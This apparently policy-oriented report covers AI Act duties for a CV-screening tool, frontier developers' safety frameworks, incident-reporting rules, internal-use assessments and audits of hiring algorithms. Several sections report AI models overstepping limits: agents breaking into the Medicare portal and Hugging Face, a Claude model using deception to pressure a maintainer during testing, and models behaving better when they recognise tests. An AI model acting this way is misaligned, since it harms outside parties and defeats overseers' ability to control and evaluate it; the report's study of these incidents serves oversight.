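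The two assessments overlap. For example, both would cover who can see applicants' CVs and how long the council keeps them. The fundamental rights assessment covers a wider range of rights, such as workers' right to be consulted. Where the data protection assessment already answers a question, the council can refer to it or copy the relevant part. It should still check that the copied text answers the broader question, because an employer could store certificates securely but misread them.

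### How an operator becomes a developer

Under Article 25, an operator takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that rebrands the screening tool and sells it as "AgencyMatch" legally becomes its developer, though the agency's contract with the original company can allocate the duties differently.

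A chain that uses an AI hiring tool might retrain it on the chain's past hiring decisions or start using it to choose staff for promotion. Either change can be a substantial modification, so the chain should get the developer's written view before it changes the tool's settings, data or use.

**Repurposing.** An employer could fall into this category without buying any recruitment software. If the chain tells its recruiters to paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten candidates, it has probably turned the chatbot into a high-risk system and become its developer. Its duties would then include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

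The original developer is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but must help the new developer. The European Parliament and Council specified this summer that this help includes adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. However, an original developer that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to help. If the chatbot's terms rule this out, the chain has all the developer's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

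### What the developer and the employer each cannot see

The screening company knows how the tool works and which version made each decision. The chain has the original certificates and knows whom it interviewed and hired. Neither can easily recognise a wrongful rejection without the other's information.

Complaints alone won't close this gap. If 1 in 200 wrongly rejected applicants complains, the chain, which wrongly rejects 40 a year, will receive about one complaint every five years. All the developer's customers together would receive about nine a year, probably each at a different employer. Each employer could reasonably treat its complaint as a one-off, and only the developer could see the pattern, if employers passed the complaints on.

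The chain can find the fault much faster by checking the tool's rejections against the original certificates. The tool would reject about 200 of the 800 applicants who send scans each year. Checking all of these rejections would take less than seven hours a year and should reveal all 40 mistakes. Recruiters would need to know which qualification the tool reported as missing, which may be recorded only in the developer's logs.

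Under EU law, operators that use sensitive data to look for bias may not give other parties access to those data. An employer could therefore test whether a hiring tool treats disabled applicants worse and report the result to the developer, but could not send the developer the records used in the test.

There is little public evidence of how long this division of knowledge delays corrections. In FRA's interviews, a school operator recognised that a reading test might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they might not know certain words or references. It asked the developer, which alone could change the test, to adjust the texts and to let schools register these children as second-language learners. FRA does not report how long this took.

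Some operators don't find out whether their AI system's alerts were useful. An asylum authority used AI to find security-related information in interviews and sent the resulting reports to the security authorities, but never heard back. Without feedback, it can't tell the developer which alerts were useful and which were false.

A supplier may also find a fault and not report it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't report the fault for at least 29 days, although the agency that could repair the portal was not its customer.

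### What the contract should require

Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, with an exception for some free and open-source software. The agreement has to specify the information and technical access the developer needs. The article sets no such requirement for the contract between developer and operator. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but only for contracts between developers and their suppliers. An employer that runs a high-risk system can borrow from these terms but has to negotiate its own contract with the developer.

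| What the employer would otherwise lack | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Evidence about its own applicants | Test results by document type and group, and a trial on old applications before the employer pays |
| The reason for each rejection | The extracted text, the missing requirement and the version of the tool, in a form the employer can download |
| Warning of changes | Thirty days' notice of a new version, with test results, and the right to stay on the old one while the employer tests it |
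| News of faults at other employers | Notice within one day of a confirmed fault that could affect its applicants |
| Control in an emergency | A switch for automatic rejections that the employer can use without permission or a penalty |
| Help after the contract ends | Access to logs and a contact for complaints for a further year |

In return, the employer should accept duties, such as forwarding complaints about wrongful rejections within one working day, checking an agreed number of rejections against the original documents each month, and reporting the totals. The contract should say that reporting a fault does not count as admitting liability, because otherwise the employer's lawyers may advise it not to report faults.

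A small employer may be unable to negotiate any of this with a large supplier, but it can still ask the questions before signing, choose a competitor that answers them, or buy through a trade association that negotiates for hundreds of members. One developer told FRA that it had no internal guidelines on fundamental rights because customers had not shown enough interest. That is only one company's explanation, but it suggests that buyers who ask might get more than the standard contract offers.

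## How developers of the most capable models time their assessments and safeguards

The CV-screening tool may run on a language model from another company. That company can't test whether its model misreads forklift licences, because it doesn't know anyone will use it for that. The same model may also write software, answer medical questions and manage email. Developers of general-purpose models can't list every use in advance, so they mainly assess what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and who could use that ability.

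Developers often change their models, which can make last month's test results misleading. A company's own staff often use a new model long before the public does, to write code, run experiments and train the next model. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was working inside OpenAI, so an assessment just before a public release would have come too late to prevent this.

### The timetable in the EU's code of practice

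The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets dates for risk assessments and safeguards. It applies to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

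Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to meet the Act's requirements in another way. Signing doesn't prove compliance.

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards that each tier will require. It also estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier, so that it has time to build those safeguards.

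During development, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as a date, an amount of computing power used in training, a new group of users or access to a new tool. Before release, it carries out a full assessment. It identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

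Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 20 April 2027 that it is developing its first such model, and releases the model on 1 June.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after the notification and two weeks before release | 18 May 2027 |
| Give the framework to the AI Office | Five business days after approval | 25 May 2027 |
| Finish the full assessment | Before release | 31 May 2027 |
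| Submit the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office trusts the company's good faith and has an interim report | 1 June or 22 June 2027 |
| Update the model report | Every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | 1 December 2027 |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if it may no longer be adequate | 1 June 2028 |

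The model report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its conclusion assumes the model cannot work unsupervised for more than a day. If the model later works unsupervised for a week, the report clearly needs updating. The report also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can read some of the model's actual answers.

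If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its explanation, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. For other events, such as a serious incident or a near miss, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". This is one of the few places where the European Commission's text doesn't specify a number of days, although the AI Office may most need a current assessment after an incident.

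After release, the company monitors the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums. It also gives independent evaluators free access and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The timetable is weaker for models that only employees use. The company promises to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, and its trigger points may include internal access. But the deadlines for the full assessment and the model report are tied only to public release. A company could use a model internally for six months based on quick tests, and the AI Office might not receive a report until the day the model is released to the public.

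### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

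In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that an association of small technology companies called Europe's response "silence".

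The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

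OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

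*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that in early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research activities, which is a legal obstacle to any investigation. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act, while Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will struggle to enforce any pre-release check that a company promised, and the Act would apply fully only once the model was on sale, even if the model had been involved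 in an attack before then.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

AI companies wrote safety frameworks before the EU asked for them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these frameworks provided a foundation for the AI Act and for the laws in California and New York.

In its original framework, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped that approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the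 one that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, and the old commitment might have been too strict. But anyone could have checked whether Anthropic kept that commitment, and now outsiders can't tell in advance what would make the company stop.

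The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes a "High" level, at which a model could make known routes to severe harm easier, from a "Critical" level, at which it could open new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and uses early tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so this comparison may need checking against later texts.

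| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A release, a threshold for dangerous capabilities or uses, and a regular risk report | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use one, or a much more capable agent, even if only staff use it | Regular early tests, with an alert as a model approaches a critical level |
| Safeguards before release | For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons: filters, vetted access for exempt users, and protection against theft | At the High level, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | At a critical level, a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable |
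| Safeguards before internal use | A review before internal deployment, with isolated environments and automated monitoring | Security controls at the High level, and safeguards during development at the Critical level | A similar review before large-scale internal use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research |
| After a failure | A channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, and protection from retaliation | Investigation and external reporting of critical incidents, and published reports on misalignment | Information to governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced |

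All three companies require more safeguards as a model becomes more capable, so they need to notice when it crosses a threshold, which can be difficult. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubling would bring an 81-fold gain. Measuring this would take months, during which the models would keep improving. The policy also lets Anthropic act when it expects a doubling, which is safer but depends on the company's own forecast.

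The policy is also less strict about missed goals than about thresholds. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety work and publicly grades its progress, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments, so missing one need not delay a model.

### Incident rules in the EU, California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, both require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. Their time limits differ from those in the EU's code.

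| Rules | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
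| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

In the EU, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the European Commission's code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In New York, the 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation can postpone the deadline.

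Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on how the rules define one. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's server without injuring anyone, the developer would therefore often not have to report it under the Californian rule, but the EU's code might require a report within five days.

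SB 53 regulates internal use more strictly than the EU's code does. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer doesn't need the state's approval, but the summaries should alert the state to dangerous models that may never be released.

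### Assessing a model before staff use it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. This year's break-ins are strong evidence for that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, and an outsider can't learn about these by questioning the model.

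Internal use can also be extensive. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs before it documented the Medicare breach. If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a billion runs would lead to about ten.

There are reasonable objections to requiring an assessment before internal use. Staff learn what a model can do partly by using it, so such an early assessment would have little evidence to draw on. Training also produces too many intermediate versions to assess them all fully. A delay before internal use may hurt a company more than a delay before release, because its researchers rely on the newest model to build the next one. A competitor that skips the assessment would gain an advantage, as Anthropic warns in its argument against pausing alone.

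These objections are weaker if companies assess a model before giving it more access, instead of before every use. A company could do a short assessment when it first runs a new model in an isolated environment, a longer one before letting hundreds of employees use it, and a full one before connecting it to the internet or letting it change the company's own code. The important fact in the Medicare case was that an agent without the usual safeguards could reach other people's computers. Assessing that permission once would have been far less work than assessing every version of the model. The competition argument remains, but it is mainly a reason to apply the same rule to every company.

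Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees. Apollo would benefit from this because it has been preparing to offer the service, but the argument holds whoever does the work. In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading AI companies to accept such evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish. They also say AI companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

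In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers the Forum's own standard for independence too weak. It doesn't require checks for recent employment at an AI company or a pending job offer, and it can't prevent companies from using future access to influence evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient if they hope to return. Letting a regulator choose and pay the evaluators would weaken this incentive. The AI Office has begun to consult experts about embedded evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

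### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes an assessment that includes internal use of its models. It issues a system card with each release and expects to publish a broader risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes the company's review before internal deployment. Anthropic argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

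In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But it based this conclusion mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

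An assessment that relies on a model's limited abilities may not apply to the next model. If a company concludes in July that its model is too weak to sabotage research unnoticed, that is little evidence about the stronger model it begins using in September. Anthropic expects this. Under its policy, an early case for safety may rely heavily on limited capabilities but will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. A report every three to six months is therefore too infrequent unless the company also repeats the assessment whenever its staff start using a much more capable model.

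METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the unfavourable material, but people who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring. This is a practical reason to let outsiders see the evidence before a company relies on its own conclusion. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and approve the reviewer.

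### Models that companies hold back or have to withdraw

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

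The article relies on insiders' accounts, so it is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of the new models, but does not by itself reduce the risks of using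 them inside the company. It also stops the system cards that accompany new releases, which makes the periodic risk reports more important.

Governments can also force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, describes such orders, together with a "voluntary" programme of government access to models before release, as a licensing system in practice.

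Companies that build on somebody else's model need to plan for this. If the CV-screening tool had depended on one of those two models, the screening company would have needed either a second model it had already tested or recruiters to read applications for 19 days. The company could not have foreseen this by monitoring its tool, because nothing was wrong with the tool.

### Tests that need their own safeguards

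Testing a model can cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

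The test ran with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. Evaluators have good reason to remove such safeguards, because a model that refuses every request reveals little about what it could do for someone who bypassed them. For the same reason, the European Commission's code asks companies to give some outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. But evaluators who remove a model's safeguards need stronger controls on the test itself. They could replace the internet with a copy or allow connections only to computers they control. They could also have someone monitor the run and stop it if necessary, and keep contact details for anyone the model might reach by mistake.

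Instructions are a poor substitute for these barriers. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, so relaxing the barriers because of it would put other people's computers at risk.

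## How to judge whether the procedures exist and work

METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring partly because it saw examples the company had not published. Most auditors, ethics reviewers and buyers see only the documents a developer chooses to send. They have to work out from those documents whether anyone follows the procedures and whether following them reduces harm.

### Five records to ask for

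For each record in the table, a strong version shows that the document changed what the organisation did, while a weak version shows only that somebody wrote it. The entries use the CV-screening tool as the example.

| Ask for | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment dated before release | A polished final copy | Earlier drafts that list misread scans as a risk, and a release log showing that the company held back that feature |
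| A signed acceptance of the residual risk | A signature under "all risks are acceptable" | A named director accepts up to ten wrongful rejections a day and refuses release for scanned documents |
| A record of a rehearsed rollback | A page of instructions | A log of a rehearsal that took nine hours against a limit of four, and of a second one that took three |
| Complaints traced to changes | A monthly total | One applicant's complaint, the misread certificate it led to, the feature the company switched off and the reply to the applicant |
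| An assessment revised after an incident | A new date on the cover | A new entry for the fault, a test that would have caught it and a list of similar faults to look for |

Only the first three can exist before release. An ethics reviewer will usually find none of them in a grant proposal, but can ask when the team will produce each one and who will sign it.

The date on an assessment proves little unless the reader also knows when people first used the system. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software, along with the date they began using it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, could not find this start date in 86% of the audits they collected. They also noticed employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. A buyer should ask for the version history and compare it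 with the release log.

The person who signs off on a risk should have the authority to refuse. DG CNECT offers a detailed checklist for dividing risk responsibilities under the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. An auditor can use it to see whether the person who accepted a risk was also the only person who checked it.

An auditor can ask any developer when a risk assessment last led to a delayed launch, a lost customer or some other loss. If a company's assessments have always concluded that it should go ahead, its products may be excellent, or the assessments may be a formality. To tell which, the auditor has to look at the test results behind them.

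### Choosing the cases and testing the complaint channel

The auditor should choose which complaints to follow, because a company that picks its own examples will pick the ones it handled well. Ten complaints chosen at random are enough to expose serious neglect. If the company ignores 3 complaints in 10, the chance that it handled all ten in the sample is 0.7^10, or less than 3%. But ten good results don't prove that the company handles every complaint, since a company that ignores about a quarter of them would still pass 5% of the time.

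The auditor can also work backwards by picking a few changes from the release log and asking what prompted them. If no change in two years began with a complaint or a monitoring alert, the company may be collecting evidence that nobody uses.

An auditor can also file a complaint and track what happens to it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its hiring-software law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

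A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. The screening company can expect only about nine complaints a year from some 1,800 wrongly rejected applicants. If complaints went astray as often as the calls did in New York, it would receive two. Incident databases have the same weakness on a larger scale, because they contain only what somebody noticed, recognised as an AI failure and reported. They can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how common it is or which company has the fewest failures.

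### What a certificate covers

In place of these records, a developer may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023. These systems are the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside body checks the routines before the organisation is certified. The certificate shows that the routines existed at the time of the check and that staff could produce examples of using them. The standard sets no limit on wrongful rejections, so a company with a poor tool could still be certified if it documented the tool's faults carefully.

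A buyer should also check a certificate's scope, because one that covers a company's customer-service chatbot is no evidence about its CV-screening tool.

EN 18286, on quality management for developers, is the first European standard harmonised for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. Developers who follow it gained the legal presumption of compliance only when the Commission listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption because, as the European Parliament explains, only harmonised standards can.

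The standard supports Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity need their own standards, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that this one "changes everything" is too strong.

CEN-CENELEC's draft of October 2025 also uses "quality" narrowly, to mean only that a developer meets its legal duties under the Act. A buyer who takes "certified quality" to mean "makes few mistakes" will be misled. The draft covers much of what an auditor would look for, including changes to a system, monitoring after release, serious incidents and cases where the system fails to meet a requirement. An annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with the older certificate can see which work it can reuse. The final text may differ.

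Developers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance, so a brochure that mentions EN 18286 may mean only that the company believes it follows the standard. The buyer should ask who checked. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has also asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

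### Recalls of AI medical devices

Some of the best data on what happens to AI products after release comes from medicine, because the FDA, the US regulator, publishes both the devices it clears and the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

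About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. That route doesn't require manufacturers to run new tests on patients. Part of the difference may come from timing, since any recall of a device cleared in 2023 had to be early to appear in the study.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. This is consistent with the idea that testing before release prevents later problems, but doesn't prove it, because manufacturers that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. The researchers also relied on published summaries, so some devices with no reported validation may have had unpublished tests.

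A second study makes the link look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be slightly lower or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls, a firmer conclusion than the interval supports. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent tests of the link.

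Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because a recall can mean that a manufacturer tested badly or that it monitored well and acted on what it found. In Lee's study, companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may explain the disparity. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers to report faults and more staff to run a recall. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it does not count faults repaired in routine updates, including any made under a predetermined change control plan.

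The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures in Lee's study. This is a reason to treat the exact percentages with some caution, though the statement is not a correction.

If a software supplier has had a recall, it is more useful for a hospital buyer to ask how the supplier found the fault and whether it has finished the repair than to reject the supplier because of the recall. In Lee's study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the data ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

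### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year for differences by sex and race, to publish the results and to tell applicants about the tools. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with bad results if it publishes them.

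For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which they found no audit report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have done an audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law reduces discrimination.

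An auditor with access to the company can ask for its written reason for treating a tool as outside a law's scope. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give the software's score less weight. The auditor can check that claim by looking at how often recruiters overrule the score.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published by employers, vendors and auditors, and by November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random. Readers cannot learn from such an audit how the tool treats people. One auditing firm marked tools as "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

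Missing data caused a larger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a tool accepts 400 of 500 men and 360 of 500 women, the rates are 80% and 72%, and the ratio is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9, which is above that threshold. But if the tool also rejected 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would be 360 out of 600, or 60%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

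That is the worst case, and it is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the same assumption to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%. Even without any adjustment, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

A bias audit would also miss the screening tool's fault. Five wrongful rejections among 100,000 applications would not noticeably change any of its ratios, and the law does not require figures on foreign diplomas or scanned certificates.

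The Comptroller's audit examined the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. DLA Piper reports that the agency did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. An outside reviewer who asked only whether the agency had a procedure would not have learned that the agency hadn't followed it.

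Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations, and the agency told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody has complained about. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

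Public bodies have similar gaps in overseeing their own systems. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, a post by another firm that sells audits, reports that the New York State Comptroller found that none of the state agencies reviewed regularly checked their AI for accuracy, bias or reliability. The motor vehicles department had an AI policy but exempted its facial recognition system. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, after a 2026 audit of New York City's AI governance, a spokesperson said the city's latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Listing more tools is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone tests them.

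### What six European organisations could put into practice

Published documents can't show what happens inside an organisation. AIOLIA, an EU-funded research project, worked with practitioners to turn ethical principles into specific measures. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) describes six cases, including medical, recruitment and security settings. In each case, academic and industrial partners chose the principles that mattered, broke them into parts and listed measures for each part. They produced 175 measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational.

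Companies found it more natural to discuss ethics as risk management, and Bayerl and colleagues recommend starting with that framing. An ethics reviewer may get a better answer by asking "What could go wrong, and who would stop it?" than by asking how a project respects human agency.

The partners listed only technical measures for human oversight, although oversight depends on people having the time and authority to disagree with a system. One case included a warning that staff could become "passive validators" of AI decisions, and that organisations might later replace experts with people less able to spot subtle errors. Bayerl and colleagues also report that data scientists tend to favour technical solutions and lawyers tend to favour governance. An auditor should therefore ask who took part in writing an organisation's list of measures.

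The project recommends that organisations record disagreements as well as decisions, which would help an auditor see whether anyone challenged the assessment. It also recommends that they label measures for an unfinished system as preliminary and revisit them once the system is in place, so that nobody, including an auditor, mistakes a plan for a working safeguard.

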